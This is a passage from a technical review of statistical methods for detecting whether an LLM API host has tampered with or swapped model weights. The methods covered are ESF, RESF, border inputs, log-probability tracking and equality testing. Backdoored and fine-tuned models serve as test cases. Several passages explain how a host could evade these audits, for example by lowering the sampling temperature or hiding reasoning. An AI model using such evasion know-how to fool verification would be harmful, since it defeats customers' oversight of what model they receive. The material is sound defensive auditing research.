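| Unrecorded probability | $N_E$ | False-alarm rate of Rule E | Detection by Rule E |
|---|---|---|---|
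| 0.1% | 11 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% | 49% |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 20% |

The formula never gives less than one draw, so the false-alarm rate equals $p_{\text{out}}$ whenever $p_{\text{out}}$ is above 1%. For example, seven tokens with 0.7% probability each, too rare to record, raise the false-alarm rate to about 5%. Rounding down instead would give an $N_E$ of 0 in these cases and disable the rule. RESF's tendency to select confident prompts also lowers the rate, because these prompts leave less probability unrecorded.

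Prompts on which the model is very confident cause the opposite problem. If top-p removed every token but one from the recording, $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. Seeing another token in the host's answers would still not prove tampering. On the earlier prompt, where one token had a probability of 99.2% at temperature 0.7, an intact host running at temperature 1 would return the other token at least once in 100 draws about 97% of the time.

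### Fitting a temperature and testing what is left

RESF's other rule, Rule P, looks at the proportions of the tokens. From the 30th draw onward, it repeats the same calculation after every answer. It starts by finding the sharpening exponent β that best explains the counts $n_i$ so far. This is the value at which the answers' average recorded log-probability equals the average that the temperature family predicts:

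$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i \ln p_i = \sum_i q_i(\beta)\ln p_i$$

Mikhaylovskiy applies the same maximum-likelihood condition to ordinary text. The fitted value, $\hat\beta$, gives an expected count for each token, and Pearson's chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{\big(n_i - n\,q_i(\hat\beta)\big)^2}{n\,q_i(\hat\beta)}$$

If the weights are intact, only chance separates the two sets of counts and the statistic stays small. How small depends on the degrees of freedom, meaning the number of ways in which the counts can still disagree with the prediction. Shier (2004), in *Statistics*, gives the standard rule, which is to take the number of categories and subtract one, then subtract one more for each fitted parameter. Three tokens and one fitted β leave one degree of freedom. (Hu and colleagues count the unrecorded tokens as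 a further category, which would leave two.)

The threshold also has to allow for repeated testing. A test run after every draw from the 30th to the 100th has 71 chances to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that monitor model quality, reports that a common test, repeated after every observation with no correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Hu and colleagues divide their allowed false-alarm rate of 5% by 71, so each test may raise a false alarm only 0.07% of the time. With one degree of freedom, this raises the threshold from 3.84 to 11.5. The correction is stricter than it needs to be, because successive tests share nearly all their answers.

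Suppose the owner has recorded 60/30/10 for "Yes", "Sure" and "No", and the auditor collects 100 answers. The table works through three possible results.

| | Yes | Sure | No | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts after the temperature is halved | 78 | 20 | 2 | |
| Expected at the fitted β of 2.00 | 78.3 | 19.6 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| Counts after a change of weights | 78 | 5 | 17 | |
| Expected at the fitted β of 1.16 | 63.6 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 32.9 |
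| Counts after a subtler change of weights | 50 | 30 | 20 | |
| Expected at the fitted β of 0.53 | 48.0 | 33.3 | 18.7 | 0.5 |

When the temperature has been halved, some temperature fits the counts almost exactly. No temperature fits the counts of 78/5/17. At the best-fitting temperature, the expected number of "Sure" answers is 28, but there were only 5. This shortfall contributes 19.3 to the statistic, and the surplus of "No" contributes 10.4. The total over all three answers is 32.9, nearly three times the threshold. Since the statistic grows in proportion to the number of answers sampled, it would typically cross the threshold after about 35.

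The 50/30/20 model passes easily if β can take any value, as expected from the earlier estimate that a higher temperature explains 93% of the evidence. At these proportions, the statistic would need about 2,260 answers to reach 11.5, and RESF allows only 100.

According to *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an alarm from Rule P means that temperature can't be the only cause, but the cause could still be a repetition penalty or a default system prompt, which honest providers also use. For example, a repetition penalty that made "Sure" less likely because the word was in the prompt could produce something like 78/5/17 with the original weights.

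### What the two methods detected

Both groups tested the same five models and the same kinds of tampering, though each made its own altered copies. The table shows the percentage of tests that detected tampering using a single prompt, with ESF first and RESF second.

| Tampering | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 95 / 79 | 98 / 80 | 98 / 88 | 100 / 82 | 72 / 75 |
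| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 46 / 59 | 71 / 73 | 81 / 73 | 95 / 50 | 55 / 70 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 69 / 38 | 56 / 37 | 66 / 64 | 80 / 39 | 64 / 32 |
| Backdoor, all weights | 92 / 89 | 99 / 84 | 99 / 88 | 100 / 76 | 76 / 77 |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 48 / 62 | 66 / 73 | 82 / 74 | 96 / 59 | 65 / 70 |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 75 / 42 | 80 / 36 | 66 / 55 | 87 / 35 | 63 / 42 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 81 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 71 / 84 | 71 / 62 | 56 / 67 |
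| Quantization to 8 bits | 63 / 45 | 43 / 73 | 66 / 82 | 54 / 38 | 50 / 62 |

ESF did better in 25 of the 40 comparisons, even though it used one answer per prompt and RESF could use up to 100. Its largest advantage was in detecting LoRA tampering, which RESF missed more than half the time on every model except Llama 3.2 1B. The comparison is only rough, because the hosts' sampling settings may have differed. With five prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2% of tampered copies in every row, and RESF detected at least 96.4%.

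Replacing the whole model was easier to detect, at least for ESF. With one prompt, ESF detected a substitute from another model family at least 99.8% of the time. The hardest substitution to detect was Qwen2.5-7B in place of a smaller model from the same family, at 66.6%. RESF detected 80% to 93% of substitutes from other families with one prompt and nearly all of them with five.

RESF detected the change after only ten steps of fine-tuning on the poisoned data, 37.65% of the time with one prompt and 98.8% with five. Changing the host's top-p or top-k made little difference. For a backdoor trained into all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, detection with one prompt stayed between 89% and 92% for every top-p from 0.7 to 0.99 and every top-k from 20 to 100. When the backdoor was trained with LoRA, it fell from 45% at a top-k of 20 to 38% at 100.

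Temperature mattered more, and at 0.1 the test detected as few as 84.7% of the backdoored copies even with five prompts. At this temperature, as at zero, tampering shows only if it has changed the model's most likely token. Suppose an altered model answers 78/5/17 at the recording temperature of 0.7, where Rule P would detect it after about 35 answers. At 0.1, there is a 99.8% chance that all 100 answers would be "Yes". A host could therefore hide a change by lowering the temperature, although its answers would become noticeably less varied.

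Low temperatures also make false alarms rarer. The rate for an intact model was 0.03% at temperature 0.1, about 0.5% from 0.3 to 0.5, 1.53% at 0.7 and 2.12% at 1.0. Hu and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1.0.

These small percentages may be less precise than they look. Hu and colleagues describe testing 100 prompts ten times each, but 1,000 runs cannot produce a rate of 0.03%, because a single alarm would be 0.1%. Their main false-alarm rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.52%, matches one alarm in 66 runs. Fifteen of the 40 single-prompt detection rates also match a whole number out of 66 to two decimal places. If the 1.52% comes from one alarm in 66, the true rate could be from nearly zero to about 8%.

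### How hot the recording has to be

Hu and colleagues restrict β to 1 or more, so their search cannot match a host that samples at a higher temperature than the recording. For example, an endpoint that accepts only temperature 1.0, such as Claude Fable 5's, corresponds to a β of 0.7, which is outside the search range.

This restriction can lead to a false report of tampering when only the temperature has risen. An intact model running at 1.9 times the recorded temperature would produce counts close to 50/30/20. If the search has to stop at β = 1, the expected counts are 60/30/10 and the statistic is 11.7, just above the threshold for one degree of freedom.

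Removing the restriction altogether would greatly reduce the test's power, though. RESF tends to select prompts to which the model nearly always gives one answer, and many of these probably have only one or two live tokens, usually too few to test a freely fitted β. Suppose tampering changes a 99/1 prompt to 70/30. A β of 0.18 fits this exactly, but it implies that the host was running at more than five times the recorded temperature. Rule P detects the change only because it excludes such a value.

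A sensible compromise is to set the lower limit on β from the highest temperature the auditor will accept. If the recording was made at temperature 0.7 and the highest accepted temperature is 1.0, β can go down to 0.7. The 99/1 prompt can then shift to 96/4 without raising an alarm, but a shift to 70/30 still gives a statistic above 180.

The search can also fail at its upper end. Hu and colleagues look for the β at which the log-likelihood stops rising, and keep doubling the upper limit of the search until the log-likelihood's slope turns negative. As β grows, the slope approaches a fixed value, rather than falling without limit as they claim. If every answer so far has been the top token, that value is zero, so the slope never turns negative and the search runs forever unless the software stops it. This would happen often, because with a 99/1 prompt an intact model gives its top answer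 100 times in a row on 37% of runs, even at the recorded temperature. An easy fix is to report no misfit for such runs, since a very large β fits them almost perfectly.

### Rare tokens

Rule P treats all the unrecorded tokens as a single token with probability $p_{\text{out}}$. As noted earlier, the temperature formula does not hold for grouped tokens, so the expected count is wrong at any temperature other than the recorded one. Suppose "Yes" has 60%, "Sure" 30%, and ten unrecorded tokens just under 1% each, about 10% together. At half the temperature, Rule P gives these ten 2.2% of the answers, but the intact model returns them only 0.2% of the time. At double the temperature, it gives them 19%, but the true figure is 43%. A host running the intact model at a higher temperature than the recorded one could therefore easily fail the test.

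The formula for the expected counts also wrongly divides by the total for the recorded tokens only. In this example, the expected counts for 100 answers at the recorded temperature add up to 111.

The chi-square threshold is also unreliable when expected counts are small. OpenStax's *11.3 Goodness-of-Fit Test* requires an expected count of at least five in every category. If the unrecorded tokens together have a probability of 0.001, their expected count after 30 draws is 0.03, and a single unrecorded token adds about 31 to the statistic. That alone would trigger an alarm, so long as β cannot fall below 1. With three recorded tokens and Hu and colleagues' two degrees of freedom, the threshold is 14.5, and a single unrecorded token would exceed it at any point up to about the 60th draw. An intact model produces at least one unrecorded token in 60 draws 5.8% of the time. The resulting false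 alarms would exceed Rule P's whole budget, even though Rule E is supposed to handle unrecorded tokens.

Recorded tokens can cause the same problem on the confident prompts that RESF tends to select. For example, a prompt might have token probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. After 30 draws, each of the rarer tokens has an expected count of 0.3. With β held at 1, the test raises an alarm if either of them appears at least three times or if each appears at least twice. The chance of a false alarm at that one look is about 0.8%, more than ten times the 0.07% that the threshold is meant to allow.

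The false-alarm rates that Hu and colleagues measured are mostly below these figures, so perhaps few of their prompts had unrecorded tokens of this kind, or their software differs from the published formulas. An owner can avoid both problems without knowing which explanation is right. Rule P works correctly if it compares only the recorded tokens with one another, because temperature still multiplies their log-odds by β. Rule E can then handle the unrecorded answers, using their probability at the highest accepted temperature. To correct for small counts, the owner, who has the weights, can replace the textbook threshold with one found by simulating thousands of tests on the intact model.

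### Combining five prompts

A test that reports tampering when any of five prompts raises an alarm must have at least as many false alarms as a test that uses only one of those prompts. Both papers report fewer for the five-prompt test. The last column below shows how many false alarms the five-prompt test would produce if the prompts raised them independently.

| Intact model | One prompt | Five prompts, as reported | Five prompts, if any alarm counts |
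|---|---|---|---|
| ESF, Qwen2.5-0.5B, loosest sampler | 11.2% | 2.8% | 45% |
| RESF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.52% | 0.54% | 7.4% |
| RESF, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63% | 0.33% | 3.1% |
| RESF, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68% | 0.46% | 3.4% |
| RESF, Llama 3 8B | 0.77% | 0.44% | 3.8% |
| RESF, Mistral 7B | 0.24% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The conflict is clearest for ESF, because Bai and colleagues state the rule explicitly. They choose the first of the five prompts at random, just as in the single-prompt test, so that prompt alone should raise a false alarm about 11.2% of the time. The other four can only add to this. The total would be about 45% if the prompts were independent, and overlap between them could reduce it to 11.2% but no lower. The reported rate is 2.8%, and with 500 repetitions chance does not explain the difference. The two figures may have been swapped, since a single-prompt rate of 2.8% would give about 13%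 with five independent prompts, close to 11.2%. But the text also gives 2.8% as the rate for five prompts, so any swap must have happened before Bai and colleagues wrote it.

Hu and colleagues do not say how they combine the verdicts from five prompts, but their detection rates rule out simply requiring a minimum number of alarms. One prompt detected LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B 37.9% of the time, and five detected it 98.8% of the time. If the auditor picks five prompts at random from 100 and reports tampering when any of them raises an alarm, detection cannot exceed about 91%, even if every prompt either always or never detects a given copy. Requiring alarms from a majority of the five would nearly eliminate false alarms, but detection would fall to about 28% if the prompts were independent.

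Combining the evidence from all the prompts before reaching a verdict might both detect more tampering and raise fewer false alarms. Five moderate misfits, each too small to raise an alarm, can together be very unlikely for an intact model, while a chance misfit on one prompt counts for less in the total. Hu and colleagues do not describe such a step, so an auditor using RESF with five prompts would have to choose a rule for combining the evidence and measure the false-alarm rate again.

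An auditor who tests five prompts and acts on an alarm from any of them can limit the overall false-alarm rate by allowing each prompt a fifth of it. For Rule P with one degree of freedom, this raises the threshold only from 11.5 to 14.5, and detecting the 78/5/17 model would take about 44 answers instead of 35. Pooling is likely to work better when several prompts shift slightly, particularly if the auditor fits one β to all of them. With five three-token prompts, a shared β leaves nine log-odds to test, compared with five when each prompt has its own β.

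## Border inputs: prompts on which two answers are tied

ESF and RESF both need the weights to find sensitive prompts. A customer without the weights can instead look for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place, because even a slight change to the weights will usually put one of them ahead. Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts border inputs. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), sends thousands of very short prompts and keeps those for which the first output token varies at temperature zero. To check the model later, the customer resends these prompts and looks for a change in the mix of answers.

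### Why a low temperature helps only when tokens tie

Suppose again that a change of weights adds $\varepsilon u_i$ to each logit $z_i$. Chauvin and colleagues measure how visible the change is with a signal-to-noise ratio. They write it with matrices, but it reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_T(u)}{T^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_T(u)$ is the variance of $u$ across tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its probability at temperature $T$. The number of answers an auditor needs is inversely proportional to $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

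Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects on this ratio. Dividing by a smaller $T^2$ raises it, because the same shift in the logits changes the probabilities more. But probability also concentrates on the top token, which shrinks the variance. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the ratio's limit as the temperature approaches zero depends on whether the top token is tied. If one token leads by a gap $g$, the probabilities of the others shrink at least as fast as $e^{-g/T}$. This is faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the top, they keep equal probabilities at every temperature. The variance then approaches a positive value and the ratio grows without limit, unless the change moves all the tied logits by exactly the same amount.

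If a change of weights opens a gap of 0.01 between the logits of two tied tokens, $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_T(u)$ is 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90% then needs about $8.56/(\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ draws, or roughly 340,000 at temperature 1. The last column of the table shows the same 0.01 shift on a prompt where "Yes" is twice as likely as "Sure" at temperature 1.

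| Temperature | Tied tokens after the shift | Draws needed with a tie | Draws needed if "Yes" leads two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25/49.75 | 340,000 | 390,000 |
| 0.29 | 50.9/49.1 | 29,000 | 94,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5/47.5 | 3,400 | 880,000 |
| 0.01 | 73/27 | 40 | More than 10³⁰ |

At temperature 1, a prompt with two tied answers has almost no advantage over one where a single token leads. At 0.01, the tied prompt makes it easy to detect a change that was invisible at temperature 1, while the other prompt becomes useless. Lowering the temperature helps at first even when one token leads. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, the best temperature for detection is the gap between their logits divided by about 2.4, which gives the leading token roughly 92% of the probability.

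The unlimited growth is an artifact of the approximation, which holds only for small shifts in probability. At temperature 0.001, the formula gives a required sample size of a third of a draw. The altered model gives the same answer nearly every time at that temperature, but an auditor still needs five identical answers to make chance an unlikely explanation, since an even split would produce the expected token five times in a row 3% of the time.

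Border inputs are nearly the opposite of the inputs RESF looks for, because a tie has high entropy and an entropy slope of zero. Hu and colleagues' approach suits an auditor who can't control the temperature, whereas B3IT depends on the host obeying a request for a low temperature.

### What happens to a tie when the temperature changes

The log-odds between two tokens equal their logit gap divided by the temperature, so tokens with equal logits are equally likely at every temperature. With the two-token prompts discussed earlier, a change of temperature could explain any shift that kept the tokens in order. No change of temperature can move an exact tie to 60/40, so all of that shift is evidence of a change in the logits.

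When two answers are nearly tied, the split between them changes with temperature. An untouched model with a logit gap of 0.01 splits its answers 50.25/49.75 at temperature 1 and 73/27 at temperature 0.01, the same figures that tampering produced in the table. An auditor who recorded the prompt at temperature 1 and checked it at 0.01 could therefore accuse an honest host of tampering.

The auditor can avoid this by recording at the lowest temperature. If 100 draws at temperature 0.01 split about evenly, the gap is probably no more than 0.004. Raising the temperature only brings the split closer to even, so a tie confirmed at 0.01 will hold at any higher setting. An owner with the weights can read the gap from the logits and could add such prompts to a test like RESF's. The owner would still need many answers at ordinary temperatures, because a tie keeps tampering from being confused with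 a temperature change but doesn't make small changes to the weights easy to detect.

At high temperatures, the model also samples other tokens more often. Suppose 1,000 tokens each have a logit 5 below the tied pair. Together they have about 2% of the probability at temperature 0.5, but 77% at temperature 1. The tied tokens are still equally likely, so the auditor can discard the other answers and compare the two counts, but at temperature 1 this wastes more than three-quarters of the queries.

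Some endpoints ignore the temperature setting. *API-TAIL* reports a probe that sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 to each of 36 endpoints and compared the first 16 tokens of the answers. On six endpoints, the setting made no statistically significant difference. A search for border inputs on an endpoint that always samples at temperature 1 would accept many prompts that have no tie. For example, three draws from the 60/30/10 prompt include at least two different answers 76% of the time. Where a host accepts only temperature 1, as AWS does for Claude Fable 5, the method loses the advantage of low temperatures.

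### Where the ties come from

Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties, although exact ties should be very rare because logits can take so many values. They suggest that limited numerical precision and variation in the server's arithmetic are the causes.

Rounding can create a tie by making two different logits equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a server that stores its logits in this format rounds both 20.01 and 20.05 to 20. Rounding can also hide a small change to the weights until the change pushes one logit past a rounding boundary and the gap jumps to 0.125.

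Rounding alone doesn't make the answers vary at temperature zero, though. The theorem describes temperatures approaching zero, where the software still draws at random between tied tokens. At exactly zero, decoding is usually greedy, so if the arithmetic were identical every time, a fixed tie-breaking rule would always give the same answer. The variation that B3IT finds at this setting therefore probably comes from the batch-size effects described earlier, which move the logits slightly from one request to the next.

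*MarginGate* (2026) gives an idea of how often these effects change a token. It compares requests served in batches of various sizes with a fixed reference run, counting only positions before the two texts have diverged. Across five models and three sets of test questions, the token changed at 0.32% to 1.27% of positions. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 short prompts, mixed with simulated traffic, on each of nine models and found 105 to 1,182 border inputs per model (0.5% to 5.9%). An auditor who can try thousands of prompts will therefore usually find enough border inputs.

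At temperature zero, the server's rounding errors can vary the answer, as random sampling does at higher temperatures. If they typically move the logit gap by 0.01, a prompt with a gap of 0.002 will give both answers fairly often. A change of weights that widens the gap to 0.05 will make the model give the same answer almost every time. But a change of chip or software that alters the rounding could have the same effect with the weights intact.

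This may also help explain the odd behaviour at exactly zero mentioned earlier, which Chauvin leaves unexplained in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. Across 93 endpoints, the number of requests needed to find a border input jumped between temperature zero and temperatures just above it. Such a jump would be expected if some prompts have exact ties, because even a tiny positive temperature makes the answers to those prompts random, while at temperature zero a fixed rule determines the answer.

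### Finding the prompts and checking them

The search uses the shortest prompts possible, ideally a single token, to keep the cost down. Chauvin and colleagues collected candidates from the vocabularies of 11 tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) used by 47 models. For models with unknown tokenizers, such as Claude, they started with the strings that are a single token in the largest number of known tokenizers. They sent each candidate three times at temperature zero, compared only the first output tokens, and kept the prompt if two of them differed.

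They calculate that three draws per candidate require the fewest requests unless more than three-quarters of the candidates are border inputs. The saving over two draws is tiny. If a fraction $f$ of candidates are even two-way ties, finding one takes $4/f$ requests on average with two draws per candidate and $4/f - 2/3$ with three, or 400 against 399.3 when $f$ is 1%. This saving assumes that the auditor stops as soon as two answers differ. The published procedure always sends all three requests, so it also takes $4/f$ on average.

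After the search, the auditor sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline. To check the model, the auditor then sends five of these prompts three times each, for 15 requests in all. Spreading requests over several prompts works better than repeating one. In the trials, five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times.

The simplest decision rule reports a change if any token appeared in the baseline but not in the check, or the reverse. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal up to a constant factor for telling a two-way tie from a single fixed answer, but with three draws per prompt it raises too many false alarms. Three draws from an even tie all agree 25% of the time (2 × ½³), and each time this happens an unchanged model fails the prompt. With five prompts, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. Keeping the false-alarm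 rate of a five-prompt check below 5% would take eight draws per prompt.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore use the total variation distance between the baseline and the new answers. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions, and runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no tokens in common. With an even baseline, the distance is 0.5 if all three new answers to a prompt match and 0.17 if they split two to one, so an intact model averages 0.25 per prompt. They then average the distance over the five prompts. An intact model reaches an average of 0.5 only if the three answers match on every prompt, which happens about once in a thousand checks. A model that now gives one fixed answer to each prompt reaches 0.5 on every check.

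For live monitoring, they report a change only if the average distance stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This practically rules out false alarms from random sampling, but it can miss real changes. If all five ties collapse to single answers, the average is about 0.5 and could fall on either side of the threshold. Changes are even harder to detect when the ties are uneven. On a prompt that originally split 80/20, a collapse to the more common answer gives a distance of 0.2, about the same as an intact model averages with three draws. A substitute model that gives entirely new answers has a distance of 1, so the rule is much better at detecting replacements than slight changes.

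### The TinyChange benchmark

To find out how small a change B3IT can detect, its designers tested it on TinyChange, a benchmark of models with known alterations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which takes an open-weight model and produces versions altered to different degrees by ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, random noise, or pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. The fine-tuning data consists of real user conversations with GPT-4, which make the changes harder to detect because they resemble what such models already produce.

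The B3IT trial covered nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning ranged from a single step on one example to 4,096 steps. The score was the AUROC, on which 0.5 means guessing, averaged over models and kinds of change. Chauvin and colleagues also estimated what a year of hourly checks would cost at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 |
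| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.61 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, larger budget | $67 | 0.88 |

Model Equality Testing, a method from Gao and colleagues that compares longer responses, was the best of the other black-box methods in the trial, but it needed about thirty times the budget to come close to B3IT. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

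An AUROC of 0.90 is less impressive when the test is used to accuse a host. If the scores of changed and unchanged models both followed bell curves of equal width, the test would detect about 57% of changed models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, hourly checks would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. Requiring a change to last for several days fixes the false-alarm problem but slows the response.

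### When the API reports probabilities

An auditor with grey-box access has a cheaper option. Log Probability Tracking sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. These numbers also vary slightly from request to request, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and counts how often this produces a difference at least as large as the one observed.

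In the earlier example, detecting a shift of 0.01 in a logit gap takes hundreds of thousands of sampled answers at temperature 1. Reported probabilities show the gap directly, obscured only by the server's rounding errors. In a trial with five models and 290 altered versions, ten requests per period gave an average AUROC of 0.915. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, about a sixteenth of the price of B3IT. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect, apparently because it moves the weights much less. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one LoRA step changed them by about a three-thousandth as much as one ordinary step.

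In its designers' tests on nine models, B3IT performed nearly as well as Log Probability Tracking without seeing any probabilities. It can also be used on far more endpoints, because only 164 of the 710 that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. However, providers can obstruct the cheap version of the test by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter.

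Chauvin and colleagues used Log Probability Tracking to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means only the tokenizer had changed.

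### Ties on commercial endpoints

The live search for border inputs covered 131 endpoints, with 78 models from 34 providers. Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this only to 76%, and including models that had to reason before answering raised it to 78%. Ninety-one endpoints, or 69%, had enough border inputs for a standard check, which uses five.

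Whether a prompt is tied depends partly on the host. If a prompt was a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. Between different models, the ratio was only 1.07. But if the weights alone determined which prompts were tied, copies of the same model should have agreed much more closely. An earlier search found no border inputs in 15,000 requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 on DeepSeek's own servers, but found dozens on Parasail's copy. This is consistent with the server's arithmetic causing much of the variation, although some hosts may also have served altered versions.

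The monitoring study used the earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues checked these once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Because of the four-day rule, they could not have detected a change in the first or last few days. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI's changelog announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who didn't read the changelog would have had no warning. This case confirms that B3IT can detect a replacement on a live service, but a switch to a different model is also the easiest kind of change to detect.

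Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done something similar. Together AI's announcement is weak evidence of that. The causes of the other five changes are unknown, and any of the seven unconfirmed changes could have come from new hardware, software or system prompts.

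A similar alarm from another monitor did have a hardware cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. The system sends the same prompts to every endpoint and compares the answers over time, using 800 short requests for each fingerprint. Leshin and colleagues point out that B3IT's prompts are specific to one endpoint, and that the auditor may have to find new ones after a change breaks the old ties. The initial search costs less than half a cent per endpoint on average, but the new baseline describes the changed model. The auditor should keep the old baseline too, because without it a return to the original weights would look like another change.

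### Models that reason before they answer

B3IT requires access to the first token the model produces. A reasoning model produces reasoning before its answer, so Chauvin and colleagues tried three ways of querying each endpoint. They began with an ordinary request, then asked the host to turn reasoning off, and finally allowed a limited amount of reasoning, doubling the limit until some text came back. If the API returned the reasoning, they used its first word. This gave them at least one border input on three more endpoints, but they had to pay for the extra reasoning tokens on every query.

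The border-input method did not work for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, where the API hides the reasoning. If the first visible word varies, the auditor can't tell whether two tokens were tied at that point or the model reached them through different hidden reasoning. A small weight change could also alter the reasoning without changing the usual answer.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes another fingerprint that requires the host to disable reasoning. The auditor asks the model for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and records how often each answer appears at temperature 1. A second version uses temperature zero. This method avoids the search for ties, but the recorded frequencies change with the temperature, so the auditor must again know or estimate it. Neither method works in its usual form on a model that always reasons in private.

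## Auditing ordinary responses when honest settings vary

ESF, RESF and B3IT use unusual prompts and look at only the first few tokens of each answer. An auditor can instead send ordinary customer requests and compare whole answers. A host has trouble recognising such requests as a test, and a long answer contains more evidence than a single token. But the host's settings affect every token, so the auditor has to decide which settings an honest host may choose.

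### Comparing two sets of answers

Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) collects one set of answers from the API and another from a reference, usually the published weights running on the auditor's own machine, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Long answers almost never match word for word, so the method uses a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

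The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor adds the average similarity between two API answers to the average similarity between two reference answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an API answer and a reference answer. The result is close to zero if the two distributions are the same. With single-token answers, the average similarity is the chance that two answers match. Two answers from the 60/30/10 model match 46% of the time, two from the tampered 50/30/20 model match 38% of the time, and one from each match 41% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41, or 0.02. The auditor repeats the calculation on many pairs of sets that both come from the reference to learn how large a value chance alone can produce.

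Because this kernel treats each position separately, it misses changes in how words combine. Suppose a model answers "hot tea" half the time and "iced coffee" the other half, and an altered copy answers "hot coffee" or "iced tea". Each word is as common as before at its position, so the MMD is zero however many answers the auditor collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel cannot separate all distributions, but in their trials it was more powerful than kernels without this limitation. The median power of 77.4% mentioned earlier came from 250 answers to 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The test also detected fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts were unrelated to programming.

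APIs often return plain text without marking token boundaries. The auditor then has to compare answers character by character, which reduces the test's power. The test still detected every replacement of one model by another outside the Llama family. Within that family, power fell to about 75% for pairs such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. A host that wants to save money has good reason to make this kind of swap.

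In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Three of the eleven passed on Wikipedia passages and failed only on programming or chat prompts. Only the 8-billion-parameter models received those prompts, so the audit may have missed differences in the 70-billion-parameter ones.

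### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A host that sees the same prompt ten times may suspect a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the API only once. The auditor answers the same prompt 100 times with a local copy of the model, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the local ones.

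To rank the answers, the auditor scores each one by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the most likely token at that position under the local copy. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, with ties broken at random. Over many prompts, its percentiles should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the auditor checks with the Cramér–von Mises test.

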